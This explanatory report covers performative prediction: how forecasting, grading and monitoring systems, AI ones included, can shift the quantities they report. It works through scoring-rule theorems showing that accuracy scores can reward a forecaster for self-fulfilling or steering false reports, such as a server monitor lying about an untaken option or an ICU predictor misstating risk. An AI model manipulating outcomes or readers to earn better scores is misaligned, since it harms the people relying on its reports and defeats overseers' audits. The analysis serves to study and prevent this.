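# Forbidding an AI system to influence the quantities it is asked to measure

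## How a forecaster, evaluator or monitor can change what it reports

People ask AI systems for facts and probabilities that others rely on, such as how likely a bank is to fail this month, how good a pupil is at algebra, or whether a server is about to go down. This report calls any such system a *reporter*. A reporter can often change what it reports on. For example, depositors may withdraw their money after reading a forecast that their bank is likely to fail, or a monitor's own test requests may overload the server. Social scientists have studied the human version at least since the late 1940s, when the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies. Computer scientists now call a prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts a *performative prediction*. It is hard to state exactly a rule that a reporter must measure something without influencing it, and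 the first difficulty is defining what is being measured.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

In April 2026, a weather station at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport, run by the national weather service Météo-France, recorded two temperatures that meteorologists did not believe. The reading jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April, and each spike became the day's recorded high. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on 15 April the temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when it rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, while humidity dropped sharply.

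Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, was using this one sensor to settle bets on the day's high in Paris. The contracts for the two days drew about $1.4 million in total, and each drew more than double the usual volume. On 6 April, a user bet heavily on readings above 21°C when the consensus was 18°C and made almost €30,000, according to Mealha's *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*. On 15 April, a trader staked $119 and made $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). After its technicians checked the data and inspected the station, Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data-processing system.

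Nobody has yet proved what caused the spike, or that anyone tampered with the sensor. Online forums settled on a lighter or a hair dryer. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* treats the hair dryer as the working theory and notes that the sensor stands on a public road. There is decent circumstantial evidence of local heating. NPR cites an analysis by the firm Bubblemaps, which found that no other weather station in the area recorded the spike, and relative humidity does fall when air warms without gaining moisture. But this evidence doesn't identify a person or connect the winning bettors with the sensor. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May. When France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket in July, its notice, ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), still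 went no further than "may have been hacked". No arrest, charge or court finding appears to have become public since.

Suppose somebody did heat the sensor. Then three things that normally agree differed on 15 April. The air at the airport had reached 18.8°C, the record showed 21.9°C, and the market's odds, a kind of collective forecast, had given the winning outcome very little chance. The actual temperature is the *target quantity*, Y, the feature of the world that the reporter is asked about. The recorded temperature is the *reading*, R, the value people use to settle what Y was. The forecast is the *report*, F. Polymarket paid on R. It later moved its Paris bets to a sensor at Le Bourget, another airport, but left the settled contracts as they were.

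If a contract defines its outcome as "the highest temperature the station records", then Y and R are the same variable, and whoever warms the sensor changes the outcome itself. A winning bettor could argue that the bet was on the recorded figure, so Y was 21.9°C. But most people who want to know the temperature in Paris want the actual air temperature, including the airport's pilots and air traffic controllers, who use the same data for take-offs and landings. So anyone who drafts a rule against influence has to define Y as a quantity in the world and separately specify which reading will stand in for it.

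### Three routes

A reporter can influence the result in three ways. The *report route* is influence on Y through people or machines that read the report. The *action route* is influence on Y through anything the reporter does other than reporting. The *instrument route* is influence on the measurement of Y that leaves Y itself unchanged. The table gives an example of each for three invented reporters.

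| Invented reporter and its Y | Report route | Action route | Instrument route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster: will depositors withdraw a fifth of a bank's deposits this week? | Depositors read a forecast of 60% and withdraw | The system also runs a fund. It sells the bank's shares, and the falling price alarms depositors | The system edits the ledger from which the regulator counts withdrawals |
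| Evaluator: how well can a pupil do algebra at the end of term? | The pupil reads a poor mid-term grade and stops practising | The system also tutors, and coaches the pupil harder | The examiner whose mark will settle the question sees the system's grade first and marks towards it |
| Monitor: will a server fail within the hour? | Engineers read the alarm and move traffic to other machines | The monitor's own test requests overload the server | The monitor crashes the logging program, so the failure leaves no record |

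Heating a thermometer to win a bet on the weather would use the instrument route. Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026) mentions an accusation that Polymarket tempts people to start fires to win bets. Doing so would use the action route, because the fire is real and a working instrument would record it correctly. A second or better-guarded sensor helps against tampering with the thermometer but not against arson.

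People can be instruments too. Insurance Journal also reports an Israeli journalist's claim that Polymarket users pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. Such pressure could change only the record of the strikes, which had already happened. In the evaluator's row of the table, the instrument is an examiner, and the system's report changes the examiner's mark. This case is easy to misclassify because the system has only made a report, but it belongs to the instrument route because the mark changes while the pupil's algebra does not.

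One act can also use two routes. If the bank forecaster edits the ledger to show heavy withdrawals, the reading is false at first. If the regulator then publishes the figure and depositors panic and start a real run, the edit has also moved Y by the action route.

### Writing influence down

Words like "influence" and "through" are too vague for a rule that someone has to check. The usual way to make them precise is a *causal graph*, in which each variable is a node and each arrow is a direct influence. Let H be what readers do after seeing the report, and A everything the reporter does apart from reporting. The report route is the path F → H → Y, and the action route is A → Y. The arrow Y → R represents a working instrument. The instrument route is any path into R that does not pass through Y, such as A → R or, for the examiner who sees the grade, F → R.

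The second tool is the do() notation from computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models. P(Y | F = f) is the probability of Y in cases where the report turned out to be f. P(Y | do(F = f)) is the probability of Y if somebody sets the report to f, regardless of the evidence. The two probabilities can differ greatly, and only the second is about the report's influence on Y.

Take the bank forecaster with some invented numbers. Half of all banks are weak and have a 40% chance of a run. The other half are sound and have a 2% chance. The forecaster can tell them apart perfectly, and it writes "high" for weak banks and "low" for sound ones, in a sealed envelope that nobody opens until the week is over. Runs follow 40% of the "high" forecasts and 2% of the "low" ones, a huge gap, and the forecaster has caused none of it. To see this, overwrite the envelopes at random. A "high" now lands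 on weak and sound banks equally, so

P(run | do(F = high)) = ½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.02 = 0.21,

and P(run | do(F = low)) is 0.21 as well. The report makes no difference.

Now suppose the forecaster publishes its forecasts, and a "high" adds 20 percentage points to any bank's chance of a run while a "low" adds nothing. Then P(run | do(F = high)) = ½ × 0.60 + ½ × 0.22 = 0.41, against 0.21 for "low". The report's influence is the difference, 20 points. Someone who only compared outcomes after the forecaster's own "high" and "low" reports would find run rates of 60% and 2% and estimate the influence at 58 points, nearly three times its true size.

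The three routes now have exact tests:

- The report route is open if P(Y | do(F = f)) differs between some two reports that the system could make.
- The action route is open if P(Y | do(A = a)) differs between some two actions.
- The instrument route is open if the reading still shifts with the reporter's action or report when Y is held fixed, that is, if P(R | do(Y = y), do(A = a), do(F = f)) changes with a or f.

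Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) base their theory in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* on the quantity in the report-route test. They call a forecast F correct when F = P(Y | do(F)), meaning that it matches the distribution of outcomes once it has been made. Such a forecast is usually called a *fixed point*.

That definition helps to keep influence apart from some more familiar faults. A report is in error when F differs from P(Y | do(F)). It has influence when P(Y | do(F)) moves as F moves. A report can have either property without the other. Consider a grader that takes five marks off every essay in untidy handwriting. It is biased, and it misstates the quality of those essays every time, but the essays are exactly as good as they were before. No rule against influence should catch it, and an ordinary audit of the grades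 can. (If the pupils read their marks and lose heart, their *next* essays may get worse. That is influence, by the report route, and an unbiased but harsh mark could do the same.)

Lying is also different from influencing the outcome. A forecaster that believes a bank run has a 5% chance but writes 60% in a sealed envelope has lied without affecting whether the run happens. If it publishes the same figure, enough depositors may withdraw their money to make the forecast accurate. An honest forecaster that believes and publishes 60% has the same effect on depositors, since they see only the number. A ban on false reports would therefore miss a good deal of influence, including influence that leaves the reporter with an excellent record for accuracy.

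### What scoring theory took for granted

A forecaster's record for accuracy usually comes from a *scoring rule*, a formula that computes a score from the report and the outcome. The best known for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. If the forecaster gives the event probability f, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is −(f − y)². A perfect score is 0 and the worst is −1.

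Suppose an outage has a true probability of 0.3. A monitor that reports 0.3 can expect

−(0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²) = −0.21.

If the true probability is 0.3, a forecaster that reports either 0.5 or 0.1 has an expected score of −0.25. For a true probability p and a report f, the expected score is −p(1 − p) − (f − p)². The forecaster controls the second term and maximises its expected score by reporting f = p, which makes that term zero. Scoring rules under which only the honest report maximises the expected score are called *strictly proper*, and this property is why people trust scores to keep forecasters honest.

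This works only under two conditions. First, the y in the formula must be the real outcome. On 15 April, a forecaster who had given a 1% chance to a high above 21°C would have scored −0.0001 against the afternoon's 18.8°C but −0.98 against the recorded 21.9°C, so a disturbed reading can give a nearly perfect forecast nearly the worst possible score. Second, the forecaster must have no way to change p, because otherwise it can't ignore the term −p(1 − p).

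In 1956, John McCarthy wrote about how to pay forecasters and explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client who pays for the forecast "can influence the predicted event". Boeken and colleagues, who quote him, say that most work on scoring rules since then has made a similar assumption, usually without mentioning it.

McCarthy closed the action route by ruling out influence by the forecaster, and he closed the most obvious part of the report route, where the client reads the forecast and acts on it, by ruling out influence by the client. The words that Boeken and colleagues quote do not mention the thermometer or other readers, such as a bank's depositors. The assumption was close to true for a forecaster of tomorrow's rain in 1956, but it is false for a system whose bank forecasts reach thousands of depositors, so the guarantee of honesty that rests on it no longer follows.

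### Why "have no effect" cannot be the whole rule

One response is to forbid the reporter from affecting Y, which turns McCarthy's assumption into a rule. A rule like this is reasonable for the instrument route, because hardly anyone wants the reporter to heat the thermometer. It is at least a sensible place to start for the action route, though the server monitor has to send some test requests. It does not work for the report route.

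People want reports so that they can act on them, and acting on a forecast can make it wrong. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads policy makers to impose social distancing, after which many of the cases never occur. The forecast was inaccurate, but it was useful because it led to measures that prevented cases. They note that some Covid forecasters avoided this problem by predicting only over periods so short that new public health measures would hardly affect the numbers. Such a forecast can help a hospital staff its wards, but it is of little use to a government deciding whether to close schools next month, because that decision will change the numbers the government wants to predict.

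A reporter can't comply by staying silent either. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the server has a 30% chance of failing if the monitor stays silent and a 5% chance if it raises the alarm, because the engineers move the traffic if they get an alarm and go home if they don't. The 25-percentage-point difference can be described as the alarm lowering the risk or as silence raising it. Which of these counts as the monitor's influence depends on the *default report*, the report or silence against which influence is measured, and the probabilities alone don't determine what that default should be. A monitor passes a literal no-effect test only if the engineers never see its output or ignore it.

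The firm that runs the server bought the monitor to get the fall from 30% to 5%. It does not want a monitor that sends the message "failure certain" because it has learned that the engineers will respond by shutting the server down, which counts as a failure and makes the forecast come true. A usable rule has to allow the first monitor and forbid the second, although both only send reports and change Y only through the engineers who read them.

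## Why rewarding accuracy can reward influence

A monitor that reports "failure certain", and so prompts the engineers to shut the server down, earns a perfect Brier score. A monitor whose alarm cuts the risk of failure from 30% to 5% can't match that score, whatever probability it attaches to the alarm, because some uncertainty about the server remains. The usual measure of accuracy therefore ranks the first monitor above the second, although the firm that bought them prefers the second. The problem extends beyond this invented example, because any score that makes honesty the best policy for a forecaster with no influence can also reward an influential forecaster for using its influence.

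Here p is the reported probability of the event, and f(p) is the event's probability once that report is out. In do() notation, f(p) = P(Y = 1 | do(F = p)). A report is correct when p = f(p), which is the fixed-point condition F = P(Y | do(F)) for a yes-or-no event.

### Can a public forecast be correct at all?

In 1948 Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) traces the debate that followed, in which the philosopher Karl Popper coined the name "Oedipus effect" for a prediction's influence on what it predicts. The worry for social science was that if publishing a forecast changes the behaviour it describes, no published forecast of human affairs might come true except by luck.

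Two papers from 1954 argued that a published forecast can come true even when it affects the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered a commodity market in which the published forecast affects suppliers' expectations, which in turn affect the price. The economist Herbert Simon considered election polls. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out the argument both papers share. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast and stays within bounds, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one forecast that comes true after publication.

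For a single probability, we can prove it by plotting f(p) against p and drawing the diagonal where the two are equal. At p = 0 the curve can't be below the diagonal, because no probability is below 0. At p = 1 the curve can't be above the diagonal, because no probability is above 1. A curve with no jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the value of p there is a correct forecast.

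Palacio-Vera points out that finding the correct forecast requires knowing exactly how people will respond to it, including how far they will believe it, so a correct forecast may exist that nobody ever discovers. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

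A correct report is no longer guaranteed to exist if the response to reports can jump. Suppose the engineers move traffic off the server whenever the monitor reports a risk of 20% or more, and go home otherwise. Moving traffic lowers the risk from 30% to 5%, so any report of 20% or more is too high and any lower report is too low. If the engineers also shut the server down when they read "100%", then 100% becomes the only correct report, because it causes the failure it predicts. Under a rule that required only correct reports, the monitor would have to bring the server down.

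A better fixed point returns if readers respond more gradually to the report. Suppose the chance that the engineers act rises steadily from zero at a report of 0% to certainty at 20%. A report of 13.3% is then correct, because they act two times in three and the resulting risk is 13.3%. But an inflated report of 20% would have reduced the risk to 5%, so the honest report leaves the firm less safe.

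There can also be too many correct reports. Banach's fixed-point theorem rules this out when a change in the report always moves the probability by less than the change itself, with a ratio that stays below some number smaller than 1. (That number is a *Lipschitz constant*. For a smooth f it is the steepest slope, ignoring sign.) When readers react more strongly, several forecasts may be correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI forecasting a bank run, with

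f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct and honest, and the choice among them largely determines whether the bank survives. Bank runs can have several correct forecasts because depositors want to do what they expect other depositors to do. Palacio-Vera calls such people "trackers", and calls people who do the reverse, such as drivers avoiding a jam, "hermits". In his model, if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public prediction is possible even where a correct private one is not.

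### A bank whose depositors read the forecast

A simpler invented bank has only one correct forecast, so the forecaster has no choice among honest answers. Its chance of a run is

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

Setting p = 0.1 + 0.8p gives p = 0.5. A forecast of 50% is correct and every other forecast is wrong. Now take the expected Brier loss, which is the Brier score with its sign flipped, so that lower is better:

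f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p².

This curve peaks at p = 0.5, so the only honest report has the highest expected loss, 0.25. Reports of 0 and 1 tie for the lowest, at 0.1.

The loss is again the uncertainty left in the outcome, f(p)(1 − f(p)), plus the squared error of the report, (p − f(p))².

| Report p | Chance of a run f(p) | Uncertainty left | Squared error | Expected loss |
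|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

A forecaster with no influence on the outcome controls only its error, but this one can also change how uncertain the outcome is. Reporting 1 instead of 0.5 raises the chance of a run on the bank from 50% to 90%. This adds 0.01 of error but removes 0.16 of uncertainty.

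A small change in the bank's strength breaks the tie between reporting 0 and reporting 1. If the bank is slightly weaker, with f(p) = 0.12 + 0.8p, the expected penalty is 0.08 for reporting 1 and 0.12 for reporting 0, so the best report is that a run is certain. If the bank is slightly stronger instead, the best report is 0. A difference of two percentage points in the chance of a run can therefore determine whether the score rewards a forecast that makes a run likely or one that makes it unlikely. The score does not account for what happens to the depositors in either case.

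An audit would probably miss this. Over a hundred such banks, a forecaster that always reports 1 sees about ninety runs, and one that always reports 0.5 sees about fifty. The forecasts of 1 are off by a modest ten percentage points, but otherwise look far sharper. King and Mertens observe that self-fulfilling prophecies prompt no error signal, for people or for machines, because the prediction turns out true. A forecast of 1 is only mostly self-fulfilling here, but it still avoids most of the error signal.

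### Why another score doesn't remove the problem

Perhaps the fault lies with the Brier score. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper score shares it. They start from a standard description of proper scoring rules by the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery. Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster that reports p when the true probability is p. A smooth rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, and the expected score for reporting p when the truth is q is

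S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p).

Each report p corresponds to the tangent line to G at p, and the expected score is the height of that line at q. Because G is strictly convex, a tangent line lies below it everywhere except the point where they touch, so for a fixed q the honest report, p = q, gives the highest expected score. The same curvature also gives some honest forecasts higher expected scores than others. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), which is highest at 0 and 1 and lowest at ½.

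If a score rewarded every honest forecast equally, a forecaster would gain nothing by making outcomes predictable. Such a score requires a flat G. All the touching lines then coincide with G, so every report earns the same score, honest or not.

Proposition 1 of the paper turns this into a general result. Take any strictly proper rule and any honest forecast h strictly between 0 and 1. There is a response f with a Lipschitz constant below 1, whose only fixed point is h, for which some other report scores better than h. The proof begins with an imaginary world in which every forecast comes true, f(p) = p. Since G is strictly convex, some other forecast r has a higher G than h. Now weaken the response slightly, to

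f(p) = (1 − α)p + αh.

Only h is now correct, and its score hasn't changed. The score of r may have fallen, but the drop approaches zero as α does, so for a small enough α the dishonest r still scores higher than the honest h. The invented bank example is this construction with h = 0.5 and α = 0.2.

One might still hope that such cases are rare. Differentiating S(p, f(p)) and setting the result to zero gives a condition that any best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 1 must meet:

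p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p).

The left side is the report's error, which is zero for an honest report. Then either f′(p) = 0, meaning that a small change in the report would have no effect, or G′(p) = 0, which for the Brier score happens only at p = ½. By Theorem 2, this would be a coincidence in the following sense. If a smooth f is drawn at random from a distribution that doesn't concentrate on particular values or slopes, then with probability 1 no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both correct and best-scoring.

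That "with probability 1" is weaker than it sounds. The assumed distribution gives no weight to an f that is exactly flat, so the theorem doesn't cover a forecast kept in a sealed envelope. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the error is, and an error of a thousandth of a percentage point would matter little.

The size of the error depends on the strength of the influence. For the Brier score, the condition becomes p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½). For another invented bank, f(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p, so raising the forecast by ten points raises the chance of a run by two. The honest forecast is 30%. The best-scoring forecast is 23.3%, which lowers the chance of a run from 30% to 28.7% and understates it by about five points.

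Oesterheld and colleagues prove an upper bound on this error for any response with a known maximum slope L. For a single probability, the best-scoring report under the Brier score is at most L/2 from the truth. The limit is about 0.22L under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened and is the basis for training large language models. If L is below 1, dividing either limit by 1 − L bounds the distance between the best-scoring report and the fixed point. The division accounts for readers' reactions, which change the truth when the report changes.

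With L = 0.2 and the Brier score, the error is at most 10 points and the distance from the fixed point at most 12.5 points, which many users could accept. With L = 0.8 the limits are 40 and 200 points, and the second rules nothing out, since two probabilities can differ by at most 100 points. These bounds are loose at steep slopes, but the paper also proves that as L approaches 1, the best-scoring report can be almost as far from the fixed point as two probabilities can be, while remaining nearly accurate. An auditor who checks a report against what followed can measure its error but learns very little about how far it moved the outcome.

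Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for misplaced certainty is unlimited, so the forecaster for the bank with slope 0.8 avoids reports of 0% and 100%. Its best reports are about 96% and 4%. A report of 96% leaves the bank with an 87% chance of a run, only slightly better than the 90% chance after a report of 100%.

For questions with more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated random linear responses over five outcomes and computed the best-scoring report under the Brier score for 948 of them. The average distance between the reported probabilities and the true ones was 0.10, on a scale where two opposite certainties are 1.41 apart. The average distance from the fixed point was 0.15. These are toy worlds, and nobody knows how closely real readers resemble a random matrix. (For yes-or-no questions the paper also constructs scores that make the error as small as one likes,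 at a practical cost.)

### The pull towards predictable outcomes

*Entropy* is a standard measure of uncertainty about an outcome. It is highest when all outcomes are equally likely and zero when one is certain. For a yes-or-no event, scoring rules that treat the two outcomes alike, such as the Brier score, give an honest forecast a higher expected score when entropy is lower. They therefore favour whichever of two fixed points makes the event easier to predict.

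In the newspaper's example, the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an expected Brier loss of 0.09, and the honest forecast of 60% has a loss of 0.24. The middle forecast therefore scores worst, while a forecast that the bank is probably safe scores the same as one that it is probably doomed. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper score, a fixed point lying between others is never the best of them. If the forecaster can report something false, a report of 100% beats both 10% and 90%, because it gives a 94.6% chance of a run and an expected loss of 0.054, the lowest available.

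A score can also favour a particular outcome over an equally predictable one. Suppose we add one point to the Brier score whenever a run happens. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so a forecaster without influence should still report exactly what it believes, and the score is still strictly proper. But a forecaster with influence can now gain directly by making runs more likely. At the bank where reports of 0 and 1 used to tie, reporting 1 now has an expected score of 0.8 and reporting 0 has an expected score of 0. Strict propriety guarantees honest reports when the report can't affect the outcome's probability, but it doesn't restrict which outcomes the score rewards.

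The forecaster also has an incentive to become more credible. If depositors trusted it more, so that f(p) were 0.05 + 0.9p, the lowest Brier loss it could achieve through manipulation would fall from 0.10 to 0.05. The honest forecast would still be 50%, with the same loss as before. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open how much computation an AI forecaster would use to increase its influence, but the score would reward using some.

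### Would a trained system act on the incentive?

So far the forecaster has known how its readers respond and has chosen the report with the best expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues assume both, and their simulations calculate the best reports directly without training any AI system. To get from there to a prediction about a trained system, one needs several further premises:

- The outcome used for scoring comes from a world in which people have read the report and reacted to it.
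- Training, or selection among trained systems, favours reports according to the scores they go on to earn, including whatever they earn by changing the outcome.
- The process tries enough different reports, or the system knows enough about its readers, to detect how the outcome depends on the report.
- In use, the system goes on choosing reports for their expected score, instead of following some other habit that happened to do well in training.

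The argument does not apply to a predictor fitted to historical records, because whether each bank in those records had a run was settled before the system gave any answer. Answering 1 instead of 0.5 during training could change the system's error but could not cause a run, so training never rewarded it for causing one. Oesterheld and colleagues make this point themselves, and suggest that such a system may not learn to take its own effects into account.

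Live feedback alone doesn't refute this reply, because the result also depends on how the system is updated. Suppose a system reports 0.9 for the bank with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, so that the chance of a run is 0.82. Ordinary gradient training treats each outcome as fixed and calculates how a slightly different report would have changed the loss. On average that slope is 2(p − f(p)) = 0.16, so the update lowers the report, and further rounds bring it to the honest 0.5. A policy-gradient method, common in reinforcement learning, tries varied reports and reinforces the ones that scored well. It follows the slope of the full expected loss, which includes the report's effect on the chance of a run. That slope is 0.6 − 1.2p = −0.48, so the update raises the report towards 1.

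A developer can also bring the incentive back by accident. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a developer who searches over learning algorithms and keeps whichever accumulates the best score. This favours algorithms that exploit their influence, even if the developer meant to select only for accuracy.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) surveys the machine-learning research on this difference. It calls a model *stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, and *optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is judged on the data its own deployment would produce. For probability forecasts under a strictly proper score, a stable forecast is a fixed point. Repeated retraining usually finds a stable model quickly if the world responds smoothly enough, whereas finding an optimal one usually requires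 exploring how the world responds to every possible model. This is somewhat reassuring, because exploiting influence takes more learning than ignoring it. But the survey also describes the optimal model as typically more desirable because its loss is lowest, which makes sense where the loss measures what people care about. At the invented bank, however, one of the two optimal forecasts leads to a 90% chance of a run, and a developer who pursued optimality there would be deliberately training for influence.

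Stable forecasts can also do harm. In the example of the newspaper and the bank, three forecasts are correct. If retraining repeatedly replaces the forecast with the probability that it has just brought about, a forecast that starts at 55% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts at 65% climbs to 90%. Retraining doesn't reward influence in either case, but depositors face nine times as much risk in the second.

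## Ways of scoring that remove the reward for influence

When the engineers moved traffic at any reported risk of 20% or more, the server monitor could not give a correct report, because the engineers' response to any figure made that figure wrong. The monitor can avoid this problem by reporting two probabilities, a 5% chance of failure if the engineers move the traffic and a 30% chance if they go home. Both stay correct whatever the engineers do next. A *conditional forecast* gives a probability like these for each response that readers might make. Boeken and colleagues point to a familiar case, the UN climate panel's temperature forecasts for different levels of air pollution.

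### Asking about each response separately

Let H again be what readers do after seeing the report. Boeken and colleagues call the target *forecast-invariant* if

P(Y | H, do(F)) = P(Y | H).

Once we know what the readers did, the forecast they read makes no further difference to the outcome, so P(Y | H) is the one correct conditional forecast.

Their first theorem shows when a causal graph alone guarantees this. It assumes that no hidden factor influences both H and Y. H then *separates* the forecast from the outcome if every path from F to Y runs through H. In that case, every model that fits the graph is forecast-invariant and has a correct forecast. If some path bypasses H, at least one model that fits the graph has no correct forecast, because one can always build a model in which the outcome depends on the forecast through that path and contradicts whatever the forecaster reports. Other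 models that fit the same graph may still have a correct forecast, as the bank with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p did without any conditioning.

Separation fails for the monitor if customers also see the alarm and rush to download their files, because their requests load the server whatever the engineers do. The assumption about hidden factors can also fail. Suppose half of all servers run hot, which the engineers can feel but the monitor can't detect. Once their traffic has been moved, hot servers fail 9% of the time and cool ones 1%. After an alarming forecast, the engineers move the traffic off every server, and 5% fail. After a reassuring one, they move it off only the hot servers, and 9% of those fail. The failure rate among servers whose traffic is moved therefore depends on the forecast.

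The list of responses also has to be detailed enough. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines a diner who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant but not each dish. The forecaster can still steer the diner to a cheap dish by predicting a disappointing lunch.

Conditional forecasts suit situations where the report affects the outcome through an identifiable decision maker. They are harder to apply to bank runs, because the depositors' withdrawals are both the response that matters and the outcome. A forecast such as "If a fifth of the deposits leave, a fifth of the deposits will have left" is correct but gives no information. The forecaster could condition on something earlier, such as an emergency loan from the central bank, but depositors would read that forecast too and react to it directly. Boeken and colleagues list forecast-invariance among the assumptions that may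 be hard to justify in practice.

### A lie about the option nobody takes

Even with perfect separation, an ordinary score rewards influence, because the forecaster can steer the choice of response. Boeken and colleagues show this with an example adapted from a 2010 paper by the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm. In a version for the server, the engineers can restart a faulty machine, which cures it 50% of the time, or replace its disk, which cures it 25% of the time. They do whichever the monitor rates higher. The Brier score applies only to the forecast for the option they took, since nobody learns what the other would have done.

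An honest monitor reports 50% and 25%. The engineers restart the machine, and the monitor's expected score is −0.25. If it reports 20% for the restart and 25% for the disk, the engineers replace the disk, and its expected score is

−(0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25²) ≈ −0.19.

The lie halves the chance of a cure and improves the monitor's score. An auditor would find nothing wrong, because the 25% is the only forecast anyone can check, and it is right. Boeken and colleagues call such a forecast *observationally correct*, meaning that it is right for every response that can occur once it has been issued. It isn't *counterfactually correct*, which would also require it to be right for the responses that can no longer occur.

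In Hudson's higher-stakes version, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. If the predictor gives a single number, its best-scoring report is exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the extra care and nine in ten die. Conditional forecasts don't help, because the best-scoring pair is 90% without the extra care and something above 90% with it, which makes the care look harmful. This false report has an expected Brier loss of 0.09, against 0.16 for the truthful one, because the outcome is easier to predict for a patient with a 90% chance of dying than for one with an 80% chance of living.

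Boeken and colleagues prove that if a score depends only on the outcome and the forecast for the option taken, then for some readers the best-scoring forecast is wrong even about the option they take. This holds whenever some outcomes are so much easier to forecast than others that a slightly wrong forecast of an easy one scores better than a perfect forecast of a hard one.

The Brier score meets that condition. A perfect forecast of a 50% event scores −0.25, while calling a 25% event 40% likely scores −0.21 on average. Boeken (2026) used these numbers in a talk on the theorem, *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*. In the example, readers choose the option that is harder to predict after a correct forecast, and the easier one after a forecast of 40% for both.

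The proof relies on perverse readers, engineers who would replace the disk only if the monitor gave one particular false figure for it and would otherwise restart the machine. Real engineers don't behave like that, so the theorem is a worst case. It doesn't rule out scores that assume something about how readers decide, or that use more data than one forecast and one outcome. The main remedies all take at least one of these approaches. The table applies four of them to the monitor's choice between the truth and the lie.

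| How the monitor earns its score | Truth: 50% and 25% | Lie: 20% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for the option taken | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Engineers take the higher-rated option 90% of the time, and rarer options count for more | −0.44 | −0.53 |
| One point for a cure, plus a small bonus for accuracy | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Penalty for avoidable error only | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score minus that of an honest rival | 0 | −0.09 |

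### Randomising the decision

The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which people bet on the outcome of each option separately and the organiser voids the bets on options that nobody takes. Chen, Kash and colleagues describe in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* how a trader could abuse one. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance, but a trader believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. Traders earn money by improving the market's forecast, and this one can improve only the forecast for A. If the trader bets honestly, the manager will hire B, which voids the bets on A. The trader does better by also pushing B's figure below 70%, so that the manager hires A and the trader can profit from having corrected A's figure.

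In their remedy, the manager chooses at random, with better odds for the better candidate, and divides each score by the probability of the choice that led to it. If A had a 10% chance of getting the job and got it, the score on A is multiplied by ten. On average the probabilities cancel, so the trader's expected score is the sum of the scores on A and B, as if the manager had hired both, and the trader gains nothing by steering the decision. Chen and colleagues prove that this works only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If one option has no chance, no score can strictly reward honesty about all of them.

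The drawback is that the decision maker must sometimes choose an option that looks worse. An intensive care unit, for example, would have to withhold care from some patients at random. Making the bad option very rare increases the organiser's possible losses. If an option has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen, its score is multiplied by a thousand, and the organiser's worst possible loss grows without limit as the chance shrinks. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to a terrible option, and that a machine-learning system would need enormous amounts of training data to learn from very rare choices.

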